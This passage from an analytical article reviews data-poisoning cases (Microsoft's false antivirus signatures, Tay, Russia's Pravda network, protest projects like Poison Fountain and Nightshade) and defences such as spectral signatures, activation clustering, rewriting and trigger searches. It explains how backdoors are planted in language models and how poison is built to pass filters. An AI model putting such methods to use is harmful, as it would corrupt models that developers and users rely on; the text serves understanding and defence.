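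The two Microsoft researchers explained the failure in conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013). The attacker had uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal, and antivirus companies passed them on to one another. Microsoft's system classified them as disguised malware and automatically wrote a signature, a pattern for recognising similar files. It based the signature on harmless code, so the signature also matched genuine software.

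Microsoft's account supports all three levels: an attempt, inclusion in the data the system used to write signatures, and an effect on customers. It is less clear that the system was a machine learning model, because the slides describe automatic classification and signature writing without stating that either involved training. However, NIST's taxonomy begins the history of poisoning with an attack much like Microsoft's case, on a program that derived worm signatures.

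A second wave of about 2,000 crafted junk files began in late April, and Microsoft narrowly avoided another false alarm. Two crafted files also ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products.

Who was responsible is disputed. In 2015, former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky told Reuters that the company had secretly targeted rivals, including Microsoft. Kaspersky denied this (Schneier, 2015, *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*).

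The evidence is much weaker for a case described in *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in the AI vulnerability database AVID. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that somebody had used a program to generate many variants of a single file, which had reached a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some variants could not run, but antivirus products still classified them as ransomware.

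A copy of the original case study, *added VirusTotal case-study*, asserts that the variants poisoned the dataset that models use to identify this ransomware. But neither account identifies a model that was trained on the variants or shows that any model changed as a result. The uploader's aim is also unknown. They may have been preparing to evade antivirus programs by checking which variants the programs would miss.

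### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about a day later, after it had posted racist and pro-Nazi messages. Tay often appears in lists of poisoned models, although how much it learned from its users is disputed.

Many of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me", which made it post their own words. 4chan users spread the trick. Repeating a sentence on request requires no learning, so these posts don't show that Tay learned from users. Reason, an American magazine, maintains that Tay also drew on users' racist remarks when it replied to other people, citing a developer's statement at the launch that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it.

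Tay did post some offensive answers without the command. When asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais, for example, it called Hitler the inventor of atheism. But it could have assembled that answer from text Microsoft collected before the launch.

People clearly coordinated to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive, though some probably just wanted a shocking screenshot. No one has proven that their messages entered the data Tay learned from, or that those messages changed its later answers. Microsoft would have to release records of what Tay stored and how its answers to the same questions changed during the day to settle this.

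### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The nonprofit called this "LLM (large language model) grooming".

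In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) then reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Both work for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to the text of their report in the AI Incident Database. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

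Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of "retrieved data" and flooded search results, which suggests that the chatbots found the articles by searching the web as they answered. Other writers reported the result as a finding about training. For instance, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says the articles entered the training data of major chatbots, which a test of chatbots' answers could not have established.

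Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as another explanation. These are topics on which reliable sources have published little. If only Pravda sites cover a rumour, a chatbot that searches the web for it will find only Pravda sites.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers trace 14 of these citations to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to others that were just as specific, so none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and not separating answers that repeated a falsehood from those that flagged it.

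This is good evidence that the citations came from live search, but weaker evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations in answers to all sorts of questions. But a model that had learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without citing anything. The network might also be filling data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt this because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, but a network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 would fill many voids without aiming at any. Lawfare argues that accidental exposure and deliberate grooming both occur.

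Three audits from 2026 examined related propaganda. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes one by the think tank Demos, which tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looks at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre in Riga, examines answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

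| Audit | Chatbots | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | Known Kremlin disinformation | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 5 | Claims by the front organisation | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI | 2 | Contested or false claims in data voids | About 70% repeated a claim |
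| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 | Latvia's 2026 election | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The percentages differ so much partly because the audits counted different things, and a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to rebut it. The choice of questions matters even more. GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage, so its 70% is a poor guide to ordinary questions but fits the data-void explanation well. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no rise in exposure before the election and attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

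In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* reported that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier work had suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher figures mainly to small samples of models and questions.

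The Pravda network is probably an attempt at data poisoning. Web crawlers have probably copied some of its millions of articles, but the audits in the table do not show that any developer trained on those articles. A researcher could look for an effect by switching off web search and comparing models trained before and after a false story appeared.

### Donald Trump and the rabies story

Members of the Reddit group r/poison discuss data poisoning and the programs that collect text for AI companies. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). People in such groups post invented stories written as personal experiences, because AI developers value that kind of text. AdNews reports that these people once managed to put the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

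A false post can change a search summary without any training, because the system looks up sources when it writes the summary. A changed summary therefore doesn't show that the model itself was damaged, despite what the headline suggests.

If the model had learned the story in training, it could have repeated it with search switched off. If its training ended before anyone wrote the posts, it could not have learned the story from them. Unless someone tests the model without search or checks when its training ended, the rabies summary counts as successful manipulation of a search tool and, at most, an attempt at data poisoning.

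*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives a similar example from Google's AI Overviews, which in February described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. An invented cat is easy to plant because no other pages contradict the story. The rabies posts could still enter a training set later, but they would compete with a vast number of accurate reports about Trump.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning project, launched in January 2026, whose stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It gives website owners links to a practically endless supply of corrupted data, which they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data includes computer code with logic errors and other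 bugs.

There is some evidence that material of this kind reaches datasets. Common Crawl has stored pages from sites running such tools, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one page from the Nepenthes tarpit in the public dataset FineWeb. The FineWeb finding comes very close to showing that Nepenthes output was included in training data, though a tarpit is not necessarily an attempt at poisoning. Neither finding shows that the material changed a model.

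The experiment in which 250 documents planted a backdoor may not predict how well Poison Fountain will work. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, summarises the risk for businesses by saying that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, but every document in that experiment taught the same response to the same trigger. If Poison Fountain's bugs are all different, they will partly cancel out, as random labelling errors do, and correct code will outweigh them. Bugs that repeat one insecure habit would be more dangerous, since Hillel and colleagues found such habits comparatively easy to teach.

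### Nightshade and its removal

Nightshade is a free program that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. Shan, Ding and colleagues developed it at the University of Chicago and describe the method in *Nightshade* (2024). The program slightly changes a picture of a dog, for example, so that the features an image generator extracts from it resemble those of a cat. People still see a dog, and the picture keeps its "dog" caption. A generator trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

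Nightshade resembles feature collision, but it corrupts a whole concept instead of the classification of one photograph. In tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a prompt. That was enough because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy".

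These tests showed an effect only on models that the researchers trained themselves. Many artists downloaded the program after its release in January 2024, and some of their pictures have probably entered training sets. There seems to be no public evidence that a commercial image generator has changed as a result.

Developers can also remove the alterations. *LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), trains a neural network on pictures before and after Nightshade treatment, which anyone can produce because Nightshade is free. The network learns to reconstruct the added pattern and subtracts any it finds in new pictures. In tests, LightShed detected Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed most of the protection.

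Detection alone may suit some artists who never agreed to the use of their work for training, because a developer who recognises a treated picture and discards it has left that work out. Removing the treatment defeats that purpose, because the developer can then train on a cleaned copy. Nightshade's creators had warned that the tool was unlikely to work forever.

### The dispute over protest poisoning

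People who poison data in protest have different aims. Poison Fountain's organisers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. *The Register*'s source says the members work for major US AI companies. Nightshade's developers want only to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would rather pay artists for a licence. They argue that artists who cannot stop a company from copying their work can at least make the copies less useful.

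Some supporters see this as civil disobedience. Wilkowski, who discusses that idea, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems this way, but finds it hard to see the methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The victims could include a programmer whose coding assistant has learned a bug, or a university group that cannot afford a large company's filters.

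A supporter of data poisoning could reply that companies that take data without asking are to blame. That defence is stronger for methods that are unlikely to mislead people. A website owner can serve false code only to crawlers that ignore the site's rules, and a picture altered to poison models still looks right to human visitors, but a false report of a president's death on Reddit can mislead anybody who reads it.

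Both sides' arguments depend on whether the poison works. If developers filter out nearly all of it, it puts little pressure on them and does little harm to users. If it damages commercial models, the protesters gain leverage, but some of the harm falls on the people who rely on those models.

### Why confirmation is hard

No case made public by early December 2026 appears to show all three of the following for a commercial large language model: that someone tried to poison its training data, that the poisoned data was included, and that it affected the model. Microsoft's false alarms remain the clearest case of any kind, and they are publicly known because Microsoft chose to explain what had happened.

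Most developers keep their training sets private, and the summaries that EU law requires do not list individual documents, so outsiders cannot check whether those sets contain a suspect page. There is also no comprehensive public record of poisoning incidents. The people who run databases such as AVID and the AI Incident Database collect published reports but cannot inspect a company's training data.

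The effects of poisoning can also look like ordinary errors. Reuters noted that the damage from the antivirus attacks was hard to assess because antivirus programs raise false alarms for many reasons. Microsoft had full access to its own systems, but when its researchers searched three months of records for signs that an attacker had exploited one weakness, they found six suspicious events and could not reach a conclusion about any of them. The problem is larger with language models, which give wrong answers every day, and retraining one without the suspect data could cost millions of dollars.

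The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a backdoor might go unnoticed until somebody uses its trigger, while a clumsy campaign attracts attention whether or not it works. Attackers' own claims are also unreliable. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so Dougan's boast is better evidence of his aims than of what any model learned.

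## Detecting poison by examining the data

Developers want to find poison before training because it is hard to prove afterwards that it changed a model. Sanitization means removing suspicious examples from a dataset before training. A hash check detects only changes made after the hash was recorded, so sanitization requires examining the content itself.

### Why poison might stand out

Most sanitization methods assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones. This is reasonable because an example that closely resembles the clean data has much the same effect on a model as the clean data does. Cinà and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker, in which smaller changes to an example are harder to detect but affect the model less.

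The assumption holds for crude attacks. An email that contains tens of thousands of dictionary words looks nothing like ordinary spam, and a dog labelled "parrot" looks out of place among real parrots. The assumption fails when each poisoned example is nearly normal. The chaff on Abilene changed each traffic measurement only slightly, and a planted post that praises Citroen reads like any other opinion about cars. The trade-off applies to single examples, and an attacker can make up for weak ones by coordinating many.

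### Distance, neighbours and training loss

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters. To use any of them, the developer represents each example as a list of numbers, scores how suspicious it is, discards the highest-scoring examples in each class (the top 5%, for instance) and trains on the rest.

| Filter | Suspicion score |
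|---|---|
| Class centre | Distance from the average of all examples with the same label |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two classes' averages |
| Neighbour distance | Distance to the fifth-nearest example |
| Training loss | Error on the example of a model trained on the whole dataset |
| Residual | Length of the part that lies outside the data's main components |

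The slab filter ignores differences that are irrelevant to the classification. In a spam dataset, for example, it may not flag a message for its unusual length but may flag one labelled "spam" that reads like legitimate mail. The loss filter catches many mislabelled examples, because a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled dogs fits a dog labelled "parrot" badly. The residual filter uses the same calculation as the Abilene traffic detector.

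None of the five methods needs trusted clean data, which makes them easy to use. However, the poison influences the averages, components and model that the developer uses to detect it.

Another check compares labels instead of distances. The developer runs each picture through a trained network, finds the pictures with the most similar features, and discards the original if its label differs from the most common label among them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as a defence against feature collision, in which a poisoned picture of a dog has features close to those of a fish. Most of that picture's neighbours should therefore be labelled "fish". The method needs a network that already produces useful features, and it fails if the attacker adds enough poisoned pictures with similar features to outnumber the clean neighbours.

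### Spectral signatures

A network that has learned a backdoor has to recognise the trigger, so poisoned examples may share a strong internal feature that other examples in their class lack. Tran, Li and Madry used this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take one class at a time, record the features *R*(*x*) of each example *x*, and subtract the class average *μ*.
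3. Find the direction *v*, of length 1, in which the results vary most. This is the first component from PCA, also called the top singular vector.
4. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *μ*) · *v*)².
5. Discard the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose 1,000 pictures are labeled "parrot", but 50 of them show dogs with yellow stickers. The sticker shifts a picture's features by 10 units in one direction, which adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75, to the variance in that direction. If the clean pictures have a variance of 1 in that direction and no more than 4 in any other, *v* points along the sticker's direction. The poisoned pictures then score about 90, and the clean ones average just over 1.

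With only five poisoned pictures, the sticker adds 0.5 to the variance. Now *v* points along some ordinary difference between parrots, such as their size in the picture, and the poisoned pictures no longer stand out. The method therefore needs many poisoned pictures in a class or a trigger with a very strong effect.

In their experiments, Tran and colleagues often removed all the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. They argued that an undetectable backdoor would have to avoid leaving this signature.

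A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack that largely evaded this defence. Its poisoned pictures have correct labels and never show the trigger. The researchers made the test easier for the defence by revealing which class contained the poison and letting it flag 135 pictures when only 100 were poisoned. It still found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes tested, and about half of the poisoned pictures for one pair. The network's features for poisoned and clean pictures were too similar to separate reliably.

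### Clustering a network's activations

A poisoned network may classify both a real parrot and a dog with a sticker as "parrot", but based on different features. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposes looking for this difference in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an example. The developer trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activations in its last hidden layer, just before the output. For each class, a program reduces these activations to a few dimensions and sorts the examples into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

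K-means produces two groups whether or not the data contains poison, so the developer needs a way to decide if the split indicates poisoning. One option is the silhouette score, which is high when the two groups are compact and far apart. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that this score did not reliably separate clean sets of pictures from sets with backdoor examples, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the contaminated ones. This was a hard test because the researchers had searched ordinary networks for patterns that happened to act as triggers, so the networks had never trained on poisoned examples. The 2021 survey notes that subtle planted triggers can also cause problems, since poisoned and clean pictures are hard to tell apart by their features when the trigger is a single changed pixel.

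Researchers have adapted both methods to models that read computer code, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). Both still require a model trained on the suspect data. In their original form they also examine one class at a time, but text for pretraining a language model has no such classes. A developer would also have to pay for a training run before finding out whether the data was safe, though a smaller model might be enough for the check.

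### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks against their five filters, and none got through. They then designed three attacks with the filters in mind.

One of Koh and colleagues' ideas was to put many poisoned examples in the same place. The neighbour-distance filter measures how far each example is from its fifth-nearest neighbour, so six identical examples pass however far they are from the rest of the data, because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Concentrating the poison also makes it easier to design. Koh and colleagues proved that for some common classifiers, including support vector machines, two distinct poisoned points can do as much damage as a more varied set if they are repeated as often as necessary.

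Filters based on averages are harder to fool this way, since a few examples barely change an average over thousands. Against these filters, the attacker looks for the most harmful examples that stay within the threshold.

In two of the attacks, the attacker makes this search practical by first choosing "decoy" parameters, which describe a model that fits the training data well but does badly on test data. The attacker then looks for permitted examples that would lead the developer's training to those parameters. The poison can have low loss under the decoy model, so the loss filter may not detect it.

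The researchers added poison equal to 3% of the clean examples and tested support vector machines. Despite the filters, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. They also found that stronger regularization, which discourages a model from relying heavily on any one example, can increase the damage because the model is less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples without changing its answers elsewhere.

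These were availability attacks on simple linear models, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A person might also have noticed that the poisoned text looked odd. The results still show that a filter's performance against older attacks is a poor predictor of its performance against someone who has studied it. Cinà and colleagues wrote that few researchers had tested defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

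Some later work avoids the problem by proving that a training method tolerates a certain amount of undetected poison. Other researchers have tried to prove that successful poison can always be detected.

### A test with a statistical guarantee

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its test compares a suspect dataset with one the developer knows to be clean, using p-values that measure how well a label suits a picture. A label's p-value is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits that label.

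To test a picture, the developer calculates the p-value of every possible label twice, once with a model trained on the clean data and once with a model trained on the suspect data, and keeps the lower value for each label. If none of these lower values exceeds a threshold *ε*, the two models have no plausible label in common and the test flags the picture.

The table works through this for two pictures of dogs, with invented p-values and *ε* set to 0.05.

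| Picture | Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with sticker | Dog | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dog with sticker | Parrot | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary dog | Dog | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary dog | Parrot | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The highest value in the last column is 0.02 for the dog with the sticker, so the test flags that picture. The highest value for the ordinary dog is 0.72, so that picture passes.

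The guarantee has two parts, the first of which limits false alarms. If the datasets are independent and the order of the examples in each makes no difference, the test flags a picture with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)², which is 9.75% when *ε* is 0.05. The second part is that the test catches every effective attack, even by an attacker with unlimited computing power. This is weaker than it sounds because it follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective on a picture only if the attacker's label is the only plausible one under the suspect model and is not plausible under the clean model, so the two models have no plausible label in common.

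The guarantee also depends on having trusted data, and the researchers don't know how much is enough. The guarantee covers only classification with a fixed set of labels, and only attacks that modify existing examples instead of adding new ones. Neither condition holds for a language model trained on web text.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the pictures poisoned, the test missed about 2% of pictures with the trigger and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.002%, it missed about 48%, although the attack still succeeded 69% of the time (an unpoisoned model would have scored 10% on the same measure). The test also worked fairly well against gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, where it missed 9% of cases and had 3% false alarms. In the trigger tests, the suspect dataset was a poisoned copy of the trusted one. Two datasets collected separately would differ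 in many harmless ways, which might cause more false alarms.

### A filter for a billion documents

Even a very accurate filter has trouble when poison is extremely rare. Suppose a developer has collected a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and uses a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. Those rates are better than most of the results above.

| | Flagged | Kept |
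|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean documents | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

The filter works well if the developer discards everything it flags. The million clean documents lost are only 0.1% of the collection, and the two or three poisoned documents it misses are far fewer than the 250 used to plant a gibberish backdoor. The loss could matter more if the discarded clean documents were mostly in one small language or on an obscure subject.

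Reviewing the flagged documents by hand is unlikely to work, because only about one in 4,000 is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all and would find a poisoned one roughly every eight working days. A large company could afford the wages, but after thousands of harmless pages a reviewer would probably miss a poisoned one that looks ordinary. Sorting the flagged documents by source would help if many of them came from the same place.

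The attacker can also plant more. To get *n* poisoned documents past a filter, they need to plant about

*n* / (1 − share of poison the filter catches)

If the filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 2,500 still has 250 left. To have 250 left after a 99% filter, they would need to plant 25,000. Having to plant ten or a hundred times as many documents may stop someone who edits pages by hand, but not someone who automates the work. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, because an attack needs so little.

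A developer doesn't know what share of poisoned documents a filter catches. They can measure it on published attacks, but a new attack may look different. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose with no rare string, so a filter that looks for anomalies would have little to detect.

### Rewriting the data

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the examples instead of deciding which ones to discard. Some developers already rewrite web pages to improve their quality. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would also remove poison. They planted four kinds of poison, each in more than 250 web pages that had passed their filters. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

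After paraphrasing, random characters survived in only 1.2% of the pages and text that repeated the user's words in 1.0%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it removes gibberish but keeps false claims. For the fourth kind of poison, harmful answers linked to a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of the pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, which would disable most of the backdoors.

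Rewriting may also weaken planted claims by removing their question-and-answer layout, which survived in only 34.3% of the pages with brand claims. In the same researchers' largest models, a preference planted without that layout disappeared after instruction tuning. But Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and their documents presented the backdoor as a fact, so a faithful paraphrase might well keep both. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison.

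In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) rewrote fine-tuning data specifically to defend against poisoning. For each training example, their program finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. It gives these to a language model as samples of safe writing, with an instruction to rephrase the example without any malicious intent. The developer then trains on the rewritten set.

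They tested this on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests. The table shows the average attack success rate and, for one of the experiments, the total time for rewriting, training and testing.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with harmless samples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting with the same instructions but no samples | 40.2% | 5.3 |
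| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 |
| Rewriting with general security instructions | 42.9% | 6.0 |
| CleanGen: replacing suspicious words as the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 |
| Adjusting the randomness of answers | 67.1% | 6.1 |
| CROW: training that keeps the network's layers consistent | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| Rounding the parameters | 71.5% | 4.7 |

Halloran and Bhatt's main results are improvements of 51% over earlier defences and 25.7% over other kinds of rewriting, both measured as relative reductions. The harmless samples improved on the other rewriting methods by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The paper also proves that harmless samples make a safe rewrite more likely, but the proof assumes that the samples push the rewriting model towards harmless text, and it doesn't show by how much.

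A success rate of 30.7% is still high, but the test was severe, because half of the 800 training examples were poisoned. In a second test, 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful and had no trigger. Without a defence, the four models complied with an average of 69% of harmful requests after training, up from 13% before. Rewriting with harmless samples reduced this to 31%, while plain paraphrasing reduced it only to 62%. Models trained on a rewritten version of a clean dataset did as well on standard tests as models trained on the original, or slightly better.

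The rewriting model targeted harmful content, so these results provide little evidence about false claims that sound harmless. Rewriting takes relatively little computing time. The 800 examples took just over a minute on one graphics processor. At that speed, one processor could rewrite a billion short texts in less than three years, and a thousand processors could do it in about a day. Web pages would take longer because they contain more text.

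### Looking for a trigger in the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't examine its training data, so they have to look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. For picture classifiers, Cinà and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model label dogs as parrots. In a model with the sticker backdoor, that change is likely to resemble the yellow sticker, while in a clean model it has to alter nearly every pixel. The method requires the model's parameters and a few clean pictures. An attacker can interfere with it by also planting pictures that have the trigger and the correct label.

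*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar test for language models. It uses about 800 poisoned models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, call harmful requests safe, adopt a negative tone or disparage a particular person. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor.

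The most successful method was trial and error. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the other combinations, the model had barely learned the backdoor.

Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger found jailbreaks instead of the real trigger. Jailbreaks are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it. They also made the trial-and-error search unreliable. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens made the model call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

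To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusals, or other relevant behaviour, depended on its parameters for a given input. A planted trigger tends to bypass the usual mechanism, which lowers this measure. Using it as a second check removed most false hits and kept nearly all real triggers.

The researchers included the planted trigger among the candidates in their search, a large advantage that a real defender would not have. A defender could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. The backdoor against a particular person had no special word to find, since any discussion of that person set it off.

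Some poisoned models showed other signs of tampering. Their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points, while their average scores on standard tests hardly changed. But the researchers measured that shift against a clean version of the same model, which ToxScreen's defender does not have.

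## Checking where data came from

A developer who cannot recognise poisoned data by its content may still know who supplied it. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what anyone has done to it since. For a reading from the water plant, the record might include the sensor's serial number and software version, the time of the reading, and the script that removed blank values.

Developers can use provenance to defend against poisoning in two ways. They can check a digital signature to prove that a dataset has not changed since someone signed it. They can also look for a bad source by grouping examples by origin and measuring each group's effect on the model.

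### Signed manifests

Stokes and colleagues designed a system called VAMP to prove that datasets, training software and models are unchanged. It extends AMP, an earlier system for authenticating images, video and audio.

A dataset's publisher writes a manifest, a small file that identifies the dataset, gives the location of a master copy and lists cryptographic hashes of the data and labels. The publisher signs the manifest, and a certificate links the signature to the publisher's name. Before training, the developer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes of its own copy with those in the manifest. If an intruder changes one label, a hash no longer matches, and replacing that hash in the manifest makes the signature invalid.

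One hash is enough for a small file. VAMP divides a large file into chunks and hashes each one. If a publisher splits 10 terabytes of text into 100-megabyte chunks, the manifest contains 100,000 hashes, which take up about 3 megabytes. Several machines can check different chunks at the same time, and a developer who finds one bad chunk only has to download that chunk again. The hashes are in order, so the check also detects rearranged chunks. VAMP can instead hash each training batch, which lets a developer check the data repeatedly during training. The publisher then needs a separate set of hashes for every batch size that developers might use.

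Legitimate changes also alter the hashes, so somebody who decompresses a dataset signs a new manifest that points to the old one, and a developer who fine-tunes a model signs one that points to the original model. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, these pointers can show which models depend on it, provided everyone along the way wrote a manifest. Each pointer is only the signer's statement, though. Another person can check a decompression by repeating it, but cannot as easily check a claim that somebody corrected 5,000 labels by hand.

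VAMP also records each manifest, or its hash, in a distributed ledger, a shared log that preserves the order in which manifests appeared. A signature alone is weak evidence of when somebody signed, because an attacker may have set the clock it relies on. If an attacker steals a publisher's key in June and signs a false dataset dated January, the ledger shows that the manifest arrived in June.

The design assumes that all of the following are secure:

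- the operating systems of the computers that VAMP runs on
- the VAMP service, its database of manifests and its software tools
- the ledger and the protected hardware that runs it
- the authorities that issue certificates
- the hash algorithms

Stokes and colleagues consider this reasonable because VAMP's designers made security their main concern. That argument applies better to VAMP's own servers than to the publisher's computer, where an intruder could poison the data before the publisher signs it and still get a valid manifest. The researchers built VAMP as a web service but report no test against an attack, and they describe it as a remedy for one class of data poisoning.

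### Testing one source at a time

Nelson and colleagues had tested suspect emails one by one, by training a spam filter with and without each email. A single poisoned example may change a model too little for such a test to detect. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing everything from one source together. They assume that the attacker controls only some of the sources and cannot falsify the provenance records. The method has four steps:

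1. Group the untrusted data by some feature of its provenance, such as the sensor, user account or software version.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on trusted examples.
4. If the model without the group is more accurate, discard the group, then test the next one.

Suppose companies A, B, C and D each place a sensor in a river and label an equal number of readings "safe" and "unsafe". A simple model averages the safe readings, averages the unsafe readings and puts its cutoff halfway between the two. A, B and C label their readings honestly, and their averages are 2 and 8, so the cutoff should be 5. Company D pollutes the river. Its unsafe readings also average 8, but it labels readings that average 18 as safe. This raises the overall safe average to 6 and the cutoff to 7.

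The regulator has 100 trusted readings, of which 60 are safe and below 4. The other 40 are unsafe and spread evenly between 6 and 10.

| Training data | Cutoff | Trusted readings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 7.0 | 90% |
| Without A, B or C | 7.7 | 83% |
| Without D | 5.0 | 100% |

Removing an honest company's data makes the model worse because D's false labels then have more influence. Removing D's data improves the model, so the regulator discards that data.

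### Results with trusted test data

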